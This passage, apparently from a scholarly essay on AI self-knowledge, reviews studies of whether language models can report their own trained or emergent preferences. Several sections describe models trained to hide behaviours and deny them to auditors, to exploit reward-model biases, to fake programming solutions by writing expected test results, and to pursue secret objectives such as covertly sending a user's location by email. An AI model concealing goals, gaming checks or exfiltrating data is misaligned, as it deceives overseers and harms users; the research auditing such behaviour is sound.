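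Which desires an artificial agent has to know depends on which parts count as the agent. Suppose a company has twenty delivery robots, each with its own readable score, and a central server that holds some of them back so that no district goes unserved. If each robot is an agent, it can know its whole goal without knowing the server's. If the fleet is the agent, its self-reports must also cover the server's goal. Nobody knew whether the two hemispheres of P.S., a split-brain patient, were one agent. A designer can settle this for the fleet by deciding which parts share information and act together. Merely calling the fleet one agent would not give any robot access to the server's goal.

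### What a readable goal costs

In chess, a designer gives up almost nothing by making the goal readable. The program AlphaZero plays better than any human, and its goal is just to reach a winning position. Its skill lies in judging which positions lead there, and the goal can be readable even if those judgements aren't. Delivering parcels is nearly as easy to specify. The designer gives up more when nobody can say what success is, as with keeping a customer happy or maximising profits decently. In such cases the designer must either write a crude goal or let the machine learn a subtler one that may be hard to read.

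Written plans are restrictive too. Agiollo and Omicini note that in most BDI systems the designers fix the plans in advance, and the agent only chooses among them. If the bridge closes and no plan covers a detour, the delivery robot is stuck, even though it knows what it wants. Machine learning helps agents adapt to situations their designers didn't foresee.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI (2025)* proposes a compromise: a generative model produces candidate beliefs and draft plans, and explicit rules determine which of them the agent adopts. A candidate goal becomes an intention only after passing a check, which may require a person's approval. Other rules govern how the agent checks that its plan still makes sense and when it reconsiders the plan. The agent can then improvise a detour while keeping a readable record of all its commitments.

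This looks like the best of these designs for most purposes, but the record covers only what the rules allow through. A model that had learned to like red might keep drafting routes that pass red things. Each route would deliver its parcels in reasonable time, so it would pass every check, and the register would correctly list delivering parcels as the goal. Its liking for red would go unreported, as did the cocaine users' pull towards one button.

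## Language models trained to have preferences they were never told about

The robot that had learned to like red couldn't report it, because its self-reports came from its documentation. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can answer questions about itself in its own words. Researchers can also give it a preference they never describe to it, by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the behaviour they want). If the examples contain only choices, a model that later describes the pattern behind them hasn't simply repeated something it read.

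Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned some models to take risks and others to avoid them, then asked the models about themselves in conversations that contained no examples. The models described their attitude to risk quite accurately. But "risk-seeking" is a single broad label, and a model might learn the label along with the behaviour. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues therefore tested whether models could report preferences as precise numbers.

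### Macbeth buys a condo

Plunkett and colleagues used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 settings, and in each one the model chose between two options on behalf of a different character. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 for each character. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the model could not use common sense to tell which.

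The character took the option with the higher weighted sum, as in the study of people choosing homes. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two attributes, that Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 40 and ceiling height a weight of 60. Condo A is larger than condo B by 0.3 of the full range of floor areas, but its ceilings are lower by 0.5 of the range of heights. A's advantage is

40 × 0.3 − 60 × 0.5 = −18

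so Macbeth takes B. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 such choices for each character, or 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights.

A model might learn the weights imperfectly, so the researchers had to find out which weights it really used. They had it make 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate conversation, and fitted a logistic regression to the results. In its simplest form, this assumes that the probability of choosing A is

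P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅

Each d is A's advantage on one attribute, as a fraction of that attribute's range, and each w is the weight to be estimated. If the advantages cancel out, z is 0 and the model is equally likely to choose either option. If z is 2, it chooses A about 88% of the time. A computer finds the weights that best fit the 50 choices. If the model often gives up floor area for higher ceilings but rarely the reverse, ceiling height gets the larger weight. These estimated weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

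In other conversations, the researchers gave the model a pair of options and told it to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without announcing a decision. They averaged ten reports for each character. The model couldn't work out its preferences by looking back at its choices, as people seem to do in choice blindness experiments, because these conversations contained no choices.

The researchers also put the same questions to the models before fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model may keep some of its old, common-sense preferences and could guess those. If guessing explained its accuracy, the original models' reports should have matched its weights nearly as well.

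Next, they trained the fine-tuned models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested them on 100 new characters whose tastes nobody had trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The table gives the correlation between reported weights and the weights the fine-tuned models used.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
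|---|---|---|
| By the original models, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| About new characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| About new characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

### What a correlation of 0.54 leaves out

The models clearly learned to report something that the original models could not, but they were still far from self-omniscience. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. With a correlation of 0.54, the weights GPT-4o used account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights it reported, rising to 55% after training on reports. Some of the rest is measurement error, since 50 choices don't determine five weights exactly and even a perfect report would give a correlation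 below 1.

These averages also don't show how the mistakes were distributed. A model might have been roughly right about every character, or almost perfect about Macbeth and very inaccurate about Thor. The averages don't separate ignorance from error either, because the models were instructed to answer with five numbers and nothing else. A model with no information about Macbeth's ceiling preferences had no way to indicate that.

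The results for new characters are less impressive than they look because the weights in this test weren't random. They do show that training on reports helps with preferences the training didn't cover, but common sense about what Jean Valjean would like in a cereal could guide both the choice and the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, suggest this explanation for other models that reported untrained preferences better than chance.

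The preference for high ceilings is the model's own in a thin sense, though one could also object that it is only Macbeth's. A waiter can know that a customer likes tea without wanting tea himself, but Macbeth has no taste in condos for the model to know about. The model's report is true only because the model itself is disposed to choose high ceilings when it acts for Macbeth. The sense is thin because this disposition appears only when somebody asks the model to play that part.

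### Two habits that happen to agree

The model's reports could be accurate without introspection, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have given the model two separate habits, one of choosing high ceilings for Macbeth and another of associating Macbeth with high ceilings when asked for weights. The second habit would make the model's reports true even if it didn't depend on the first. If later training changed only the model's choices, the reports would stay the same and become false.

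Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Plunkett and colleagues had strong controls against guessing, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. They set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone, and it must come from a representation of those states. A program that printed a warning whenever some internal number passed a threshold could be right every time and still fail the second condition, because it need not represent anything about itself.

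Self-omniscience requires knowledge but not introspection, so a model could have it even if it met neither condition. Self-omniscience is more doubtful if the two habits agree only because the same examples produced both, since a belief that would stay the same no matter how the model's preferences changed is true partly by luck.

One way to test for special access is to compare a model with an observer, as Morris and colleagues did with people. *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and others, describes such a test. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour, but it calls the evidence mixed overall. In another study, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. Even Binder and colleagues'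 result may show only that a model can work out its answer silently and then describe it, which wouldn't tell it why it gave that answer.

For Macbeth's condos, the key test of whether GPT-4o has special access to its own preferences would compare its reports with GPT-4o-mini's choices. Both models learned from the same 5,000 examples, and their preferences ended up close to the same random weights. GPT-4o might therefore describe GPT-4o-mini's preferences about as well as its own. If so, its accuracy would not come from special access.

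### Choosing well long before reporting well

To look for evidence inside the models, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Qwen3 family, whose internal workings anyone can examine, and tested the models repeatedly during training. After 1,000 training steps, the choices made by a version of the largest model correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. For much of its training, then, the model had firm preferences that it mostly misreported.

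The smaller models never came to report their preferences accurately, even after a delay. Two of them tended to report the opposite of their preferences, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. A large model from another family, Gemma, came to report accurately without the delay.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the previous one. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from successive layers to see where the preferences were stored. In the version that reported its preferences accurately, they were stored five or six layers earlier than in the version that didn't. The researchers suggest that the model already has some machinery for putting information into words, and that a preference stored too late can't reach it.

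They tested this on a 40-layer model that made good choices but reported its preferences inaccurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. This looks like a real case of what the argument from modules needed, a preference that never reaches the part that reports. The problem is avoidable, though, because the same model could report its preferences once training had stored them in earlier layers.

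Atkinson and colleagues examined whether accurate reports come from the same stored preference as the choices. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair on the tastes of a single character. Both add-ons in a pair led the model to choose well, but only one led it to report accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each piece of an add-on contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. On a measure where 1 means the two patterns of contributions were the same and 0 means they were unrelated, the accurate add-ons averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

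In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. This is good evidence that accurate reports often share a cause with the choices they describe, so the two-habits explanation is probably incomplete, at least for these models. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a score can't establish whether a particular model's reports and choices share a cause. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences correctly through a process unrelated to its choices.

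### One adapter for hundreds of models

Plunkett and colleagues trained a model on correct reports about some of its preferences to improve its reports about other preferences. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the same idea across many models. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, each to behave in a particular way. One copy always recommended the cheapest home, another played down the risk of fire, and another added spelling mistakes when asked to correct spelling.

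They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the copies. In each round, they attached it to several copies, asked each a question such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted the adapter so that the copy would describe its own behaviour. Because the same adapter had to work for all the copies, it had to draw on whatever distinguished each copy rather than just contain one correct answer. In a second stage, the researchers trained the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over plausible inventions.

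The hardest test used models that the adapter had not been trained on. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator questions each model with the help of a tool and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess is right. With the adapter, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the earlier tools that examine a model's internal workings.

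A lead of six percentage points is modest, and the 59% partly reflects the investigator's skill. More directly, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once with the adapter attached. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that models trained on artificial documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. This would be expected if models can report a behaviour more easily when the training data already describes it in words.

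Larger models gave better reports. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of correct descriptions on familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 37.7% in the smallest model tested to 77.3% in a model more than twenty times its size. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so the increase wasn't simply due to larger models disclosing more by default. Training on more kinds of behaviour also improved the reports, though on AuditBench the improvement stopped after five kinds.

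The adapter was worse at getting models to report behaviour that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours from AuditBench: giving uniformly positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. When they added these behaviours after training the adapter, the models reported them 22% and 26% of the time, compared with 8% and 10% when the base model had them from the start.

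The adapter was trained on examples in which the right answer was always something new, so it may have treated behaviour common to all the copies as normal. This matters because self-omniscience covers an agent's oldest desires as well as its latest ones. Still, these models reached 8% with the adapter, compared with 0% without it.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out information the model already has. A much smaller add-on, confined to a single layer, achieved nearly 69% of the full adapter's performance, and something that small could hardly contain detailed knowledge of many behaviours. If they are right, the models had the information needed to describe themselves but normally did not use it.

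The adapter also produces many false reports. A model with none of the behaviours used in training often claims to have one, and the base model is especially prone to this. The adapter therefore helps a model miss fewer of its own tendencies but makes it more likely to report some it doesn't have, which brings it closer to self-omniscience and further from infallibility. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

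### Sixteen habits and no goal

One of the models tested with the adapter had dozens of habits that all served a single aim. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often use a second model, the reward model, to score its answers. Reward models have biases: they give high scores to certain features whether or not those features improve the answer. Other researchers had trained the tested model, a copy of Llama 3.3, to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

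Shenoy and colleagues asked this model 100 general questions about itself. Without the adapter, it reported 2 of the 52 behaviours they were looking for. With the adapter, it reported 16, including one that nobody had trained directly and that the model had apparently generalised from the others. But it never reported trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the reason for all the behaviours.

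The model's failure to state its goal doesn't show that it was unaware of the goal. One stage of its training was specifically meant to stop it disclosing the goal, and the adapter may have failed to undo that stage. It is still possible that the model knew its habits but not the goal behind them, as a man might know that he flatters his boss and works late without realising that he wants a promotion.

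The adapter may also have steered the answers towards particular habits and away from any purpose behind them, because it was trained using models that each had one behaviour to describe. Or perhaps the model had no unifying goal to know or hide, only 52 habits that its trainers thought of as a single goal.

A model's denial that it has a secret goal doesn't show whether it knows about the goal. An agent that conceals a goal uses its knowledge of the goal to avoid mentioning it, but a model trained to answer "no" whenever someone asks about secret aims can learn to give the same answer without knowing what its aim is. Training two copies in the same way, but training only one to conceal the goal, would help distinguish these cases. If the copy without concealment training named the goal, the other's denial would probably be concealment. If neither named it, ignorance would be more likely,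 though the model might still have no such goal.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied a case where a model could hardly be unaware of its objective. They put an objective in GPT-4.1's instructions and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, it had to book travel for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. Since the objective was in the model's instructions, the only obstacle to reporting it was being told to keep it secret.

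Fine-tuning the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts removed this obstacle. In each exchange, the model gave a right or wrong answer and then said truthfully whether it had been right. None of the examples involved a secret. Before this training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards, it almost always admitted to one when it had one, and falsely reported one at most 1% of the time. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model had revealed none. It still pursued its hidden objectives as often as before.

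The training worked much less well when the model learned to admit only wrong answers that someone else had written for it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has to learn to admit mistakes it tends to make itself.

The model's confessions describe what it was instructed to do. It made them whether or not it had carried out the objective, and success rates ranged from 45% to 100%. Such confessions can be honest without revealing what the model wants. Li and colleagues recognise that their results may not extend to goals learned in training, since a model may pursue such a goal without being able to describe it. Honesty training can make a model reveal what it knows, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. An auditor who gets no answer therefore needs to find out whether the model is withholding the goal or doesn't know it.

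### Changes that nobody intended

In all these experiments, researchers chose the behaviour the model was supposed to report. Ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects. Because nobody intends these, they may be more like the desires people overlook in themselves.

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it harmful in general. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained the models on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked them to rate themselves, for example as good or evil.

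On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' harmfulness averaged 0.71 after the bad training, compared with 0.07 for the original models. The trivia models rated themselves at 0.62. Across 15 versions of the models, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79.

Part of this result could arise because a model trained to give wrong answers also gives a wrong answer about itself. The original model correctly answered that it was harmless, so the wrong answer would be "harmful", which the same training had happened to make true. But the models trained on insecure code, which nobody had trained to answer questions falsely, also rated themselves as more harmful, at 0.36. Betley and colleagues had likewise found that models trained to write insecure code could say so.

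The retraining improved the trivia models' self-ratings more than their behaviour. Their harmfulness fell to 0.43 and their self-rating to 0.14, with the gap mainly in the two smaller sizes. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers judged each model by the worst of ten answers to every provocative question, while the self-ratings were about its character in general. Even so, anyone who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how far the smaller models had recovered.

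The side effects of most fine-tuning are subtler. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured whether each had become more or less willing than its base model to help with 13 kinds of harmful request, such as cyberattacks and fraud. (Such a change in willingness is a disposition, though perhaps not one most people would call a desire.) They then trained adapters to make the models report these changes.

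When the researchers asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither, the models did worse than random guessing. They did much better with adapters. On new models from the Qwen3 family and kinds of request the adapter had trained on, the best adapter got the direction right 72.6% of the time. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 64.6%. When both the models and the kinds of request were new, the adapter scored 56.3%, against 48.4% for the most common answer. On Gemma models under the same conditions, it had almost no advantage, scoring 51.9% against 51.0%.

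Yoshida and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to predict the changes from the models' internal states, without asking the models anything. It did better than the adapters in some tests and worse in others, though only the adapters could describe a change in words. But if an outsider who can read a model's internal states can detect a change about as well as the model can report it, the report is no evidence that the model has special access to itself.

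## Language models that describe themselves and then choose

Researchers who train a preference into a model know what a correct report of it would be. To judge a model's description of preferences it already had, they must first infer those preferences from its choices. If its choices follow no pattern, it may have no preferences to describe.

### Twenty models choose their work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered pairs of tasks to 20 language models from ten developers. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then had to do that task. Most earlier studies only asked models what they would prefer, and people's answers to such questions often differ from what they do when the choice is real.

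In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures to Celsius or converting 40. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, like writing crossword clues. Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even when the tedious and creative tasks needed the same amount of text. A preference for writing less would not by itself explain this difference, which was larger in more capable models.

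Another experiment used questions that people had posted on the website Quora. The models labelled each question on 15 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choices when the others stayed the same. Questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome lost 310 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use. On this scale, an option that is d points ahead wins with probability

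P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a model would pass over such a question about 86% of the time in favour of a similar one with a more welcome answer. All 20 models showed this aversion. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, because a model that no longer flatters people can still avoid giving them bad news. That explanation is plausible but goes beyond the data. The models often disagreed about the labels, and the label may stand in for something else that they were avoiding.

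The researchers also measured how often a model's choices formed a cycle, like those of the three-module agent. On the Quora questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models tended to choose the option in a particular position, like the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right, and this habit produces cycles. When the researchers left out the most biased models, the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60. They also ran an experiment with work tasks from 44 occupations, cutting off each reply after 300 tokens (roughly 200 words) without warning the model. In that experiment, leaving out the biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. The evidence that more capable models have more consistent preferences is therefore fairly good for the Quora questions but poor for the work tasks.

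Nobody seems to have trained these models to dislike tedious work, which is much of what customers want from them. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of the preferences emerged unintentionally, though they could not examine earlier stages of the models' training to see where the preferences came from. A model is unlikely to have read about such a preference in its developer's documentation, so if it can report one accurately, it must have some other way of knowing.

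### Passing a self-portrait to another model

In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked whether a model's written description of itself is enough for another model to reproduce its choices. They took the name from quines, programs that print their own source code. If a self-description were as complete as a quine's output, any model that followed it would make the same choices as the model that wrote it.

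The researchers gave ten models 110 questions with two options each. One question was whether to use a memorable rounded figure or the exact figure with its decimals in a headline. Others concerned foreign aid, the governance of AI or the model itself. Each model answered every question several times, with the options in both orders. In a separate conversation, each model described its values, its preferences and how it decides, in about 100, 500 or 2,000 words. The researchers then put this description in another model's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, and had that model answer the same questions.

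A fidelity score measures how closely the reader's answers match the author's. Suppose the author picks the first option on a question with probability p, and the reader picks it with probability q. The difference between them is

J = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty, in binary digits, of a choice with probability x. Fidelity is the average of 1 − J over all the questions. A question scores 1 if author and reader always pick the same option and 0 if they always pick opposite ones. If the author always picks the first option and the reader picks it half the time, J is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, so the question scores 0.69.

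Unrelated models score about 0.89 on average before either has read anything. Two models would get this score if they always agreed on 98 of the 110 questions and always disagreed on the other 12. A model scores 0.979 against a fresh copy of itself, because its answers vary a little between runs. A perfect description could therefore raise the average fidelity by only about 0.09.

The readers' fidelity to the authors fell by an average of 0.018 across 20 author-reader pairs after the readers were given 500-word descriptions. For instance, GLM-4.5-Air's fidelity to DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.886 to 0.831 after it read DeepSeek-V3's description. Fidelity clearly rose in only one pair and clearly fell in ten.

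Longer descriptions did no better, nor did rewording them or telling the author what the text was for. Whenever the self-description was in the system prompt, the 95% upper bound on the average gain was below 0.01. (This bound allows for chance in the selection of questions, but not in the selection of models or descriptions.)

The readers changed their answers, but not specifically towards the author's. Babu and colleagues checked whether each reader had moved further towards the real author's answers or those of another model in the same group. Readers had moved further towards the real author's in 46 of 96 comparisons, and guessing would have given 48. A true self-description could still produce this result. For example, "I value honesty and clarity" might be true of all ten models, and then a reader could not use it to tell them apart.

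### A list of answers and a written policy

The readers could follow some instructions, since fidelity rose to about 0.96 when the researchers gave them a list of the author's answers to the same 110 questions. The average gain was 0.097 in the first group of three models, and 0.046 and 0.062 in two other groups. But a reader with this list only has to look up each answer, so this result doesn't show that it can apply a general description.

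To test that, the researchers wrote three policies of about 150 words each. One favoured caution and human oversight, another autonomy and discovery, and the third whatever produced the greatest total welfare. With one of these policies in its prompt, a model answered the questions and wrote a description of itself. Other models then read either the policy or only the description. The policy raised their fidelity to the first model by 0.198, and the description raised it by 0.185.

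The table gives the average results for DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok 4.3 as a group. The last two rows use 57 of the questions.

| What the reader received | Fidelity before reading | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The author's ordinary self-description, 500 words | 0.863 | −0.004 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer as the entity described | 0.863 | −0.013 |
| The author's choices on 50 to 57 other questions | 0.863 | −0.008 |
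| The author's answers to the test questions | 0.863 | +0.097 |
| A written policy that the author was following | about 0.68 | +0.198 |
| The author's self-description while following the policy | about 0.68 | +0.185 |

A model with a policy in its prompt can describe itself by paraphrasing the policy, much as the cleaning robot reads its goals from a register, but it has no such text for its ordinary preferences. The readers also had more room to improve in the policy test because they started further from the author. That extra room can't fully explain the difference, since readers given the list of answers clearly improved from the same starting point as those given the ordinary self-descriptions.

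Another possibility is that a model's ordinary preferences don't follow any short rule. Preferences that come from a 150-word policy must have a fairly short description, but other preferences may not. The third row of the table suggests that this matters, because accurate records of the author's choices on the other questions didn't help the reader to predict its choices on new ones. Poor self-knowledge can't explain that failure, because those records contained no self-reports.

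Babu and colleagues therefore warn that failed transfer doesn't by itself show that a description is inaccurate. A direct test would check the description claim by claim. Someone who hadn't seen the describing model's answers to a set of new questions would work out what each claim predicted for them, note where the description implied nothing, and then compare the predictions with the model's choices. A wrong prediction would be evidence that the description was mistaken. If the description implied nothing about a question, that would be much weaker evidence that the model lacked self-knowledge, since a model may know more about itself than it puts into 500 words. Comparing the same predictions with other models' choices would identify claims that are true of almost every model. Babu and colleagues say that self-reports need independent checks against behaviour before anyone uses them to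 specify how a model chooses.

### A description that changes its author

The researchers also gave each model its own description to read, and its fidelity to its usual choices dropped from 0.979 to 0.918 on average. Part of this drop could come from having any long text in the prompt, since a passage about ocean currents lowered the score to 0.954. Another model's description lowered it to 0.926, nearly as much as the model's own. So text about an AI's values and personality may shift a model's choices even when it describes a different model.

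Grok 4.3 changed most, falling to 0.843 under its own description. When the researchers told Google's Gemma 4 that its description would control another system, it wrote that the system should say it has no preferences. In preliminary tests, however, Gemma had chosen readily between pairs of options, giving its more frequent answer about 87% of the time. When the researchers gave Gemma its own description as instructions, it declined to choose so often that they had to exclude two sets of its results.

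Gemma's description of its behaviour was inaccurate when Gemma wrote it, but became more accurate because Gemma then followed it. Similarly, people who defended a face they had rejected later came to choose that face.

### Rating a task before choosing it

Asking a model about particular tasks gives better results. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they offered the models pairs of these tasks and told them to choose one and carry it out. The models were more likely to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched between them, the ratings didn't differ significantly.

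The ratings also changed with the choices. When the researchers told a model that effort on a task would make no difference, it rated the task lower and tended to avoid it. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the rating and made the model more likely to choose the task.

These reports helped predict the models' choices, but the models may have made them without any special access to their own preferences. Programming tasks generally got high ratings, and tasks like counting to a billion got low ones. The type of task alone accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings, so an outsider who knew what models generally like could probably have predicted many of the choices. Models do share many preferences. In the Quora experiment, the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. As with Macbeth's condos, the test would be whether a model's ratings predict its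 own choices better than another model's ratings do.

The five models were also fairly old and limited, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, gave ratings that differed by about 16 points when it was asked twice, compared with about 5 for the others. It also failed the entrance test for the Quine Test, because it switched its choice on 78% of questions when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

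### Cautious principles and impulsive advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, got a much worse result from self-reports. They took statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as principles for giving advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." They asked 25 models how strongly they agreed with each principle, then gave them dilemmas in which one option followed the principle and the other went against it. In an example from the study's instructions to human raters, a user can save for retirement or spend the money on a year of travel while still young and healthy.

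Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The ratings often didn't show which models were more impulsive or more empathetic than others. Even within a single model, stronger agreement with a principle didn't reliably predict that the model would follow it, and for some traits the relationship was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues advise reading these negative relationships as a sign that the ratings don't predict behavior, not that models consistently do the opposite of what they claim.

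Part of the discrepancy may come from how the researchers asked for advice. They required a reply of at most two sentences that recommended exactly one option, because the models otherwise tended to recommend neither. This requirement could make a model that approves of caution and prefers to discuss both options look more impulsive than it is. The comparison also used only dilemmas on which people were divided. A model can sincerely favour thinking ahead and still recommend the year of travel, because that principle leaves open how much future security is worth giving up for it. This could explain a modest mismatch, but it is harder to see why the ratings would have so little predictive value.

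The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Nahum and colleagues asked about the tasks the models would later choose between, many of which differed greatly in appeal. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked about general principles and then tested those principles on close decisions. They also studied advice to other people, while Nahum and colleagues studied what the models themselves would do. A person who hates paperwork might sensibly advise a friend to finish a tax return, so preferences about one's own tasks need not match the advice one gives.

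The difference between general and particular reports is probably the most important, since it also fits the result of the Quine Test, in which broad self-portraits failed to convey particular choices. But nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to have models rate each course of action in the dilemmas separately, from 0 to 100, and check whether the ratings predict their advice. If the ratings do predict it, the models can report which option they favour but describe their general tendencies badly. Otherwise, advice may be harder for a model to predict than its choice of tasks.

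But reports about particular options are less useful to a designer, because someone has to think of the options in advance. The delivery robot could discover that it favoured rich streets only if somebody thought to vary the addresses. A general description would be most valuable in situations nobody foresaw, but these experiments suggest it is least reliable in those situations.

### Models that deny having preferences

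Some models say they have no preferences to describe. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 4,595 conversations with 115 models. In each conversation, the model was first asked what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then wrote a piece from the prompt and answered a survey about what the writing had been like.

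Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the opening replies and denied having experiences in 18% of the surveys. The rates varied greatly between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied both in 82–95% of conversations, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. DeTure infers that companies train their models to respond this way. The differences between developers support this inference, but they don't show whether a company taught the denials deliberately or they were a side effect of other training.

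DeTure argues that training models to deny having preferences damages their self-reports in general. A model that denies having preferences, and then picks a prompt that reflects them, has learned to misreport its own states. If a company's policy can override accuracy in reports about preferences, nobody should trust what the model reports about its intentions or its safety either.

The argument concludes too quickly that the denial is false. The opening question was about enjoyment, and a model can be disposed to choose some tasks over others without enjoying anything, just as an addict can want a drug without liking it. All of Wang and colleagues' findings would then be compatible with "I don't enjoy anything", though not with "I have no preferences", if a preference is a disposition to choose. The labels in the study didn't separate these two claims, and DeTure acknowledges that the benchmark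 measures whether a model's reports are coherent, not whether they are accurate.

DeTure also takes the content of the prompts as evidence of something suppressed. Models that had denied having preferences proposed writing about thresholds, archives and the pause between heartbeats, and another language model interpreted these proposals as a disguised portrait of a self. But models in general seem to write this way when they can choose the topic. When Wang and colleagues let their 20 models write about anything, 84% of the essays were contemplative, and memory, silence and stillness were common subjects.

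Training a model to deny having preferences makes its answer much less informative when it is asked whether it has any. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has stable preferences. If models with preferences deny them 5% of the time, and models without them do so 95% of the time, a denial reduces the probability to 5%. If training makes both kinds of model deny preferences 95% of the time, the probability stays at 50% after a denial. Training every model to claim preferences would likewise make those claims much less informative.

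A model that believed its own denial would be infallible only because it attributed no desires to itself, and it would be ignorant of every desire it had. A model that had only learned to produce the denial might know a good deal about its preferences and reveal it when asked differently. The wording of a question can matter a lot. GPT-5.1, for example, denied having preferences in only 5% of its opening replies but issued denials in 85% of its surveys. Numerical ratings of particular tasks may therefore be informative even when a direct question about preferences isn't.

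It is still unknown whether training a model to deny consciousness or preferences makes its other self-reports less accurate. DeTure notes that training on insecure code can lead to wider misbehaviour, but the effects of training a model to deny preferences may not spread in the same way. DeTure suggests fine-tuning models to deny consciousness, or to stop denying it, and then testing their self-reports on unrelated subjects. Researchers could run a similar experiment on preferences with the models that chose condos for Macbeth, because they can estimate the weights behind those models' choices. They could train one copy to deny having preferences and another on the same number of neutral examples, then compare how accurately each copy reports its weights.

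## Internal states that steer a language model's choices

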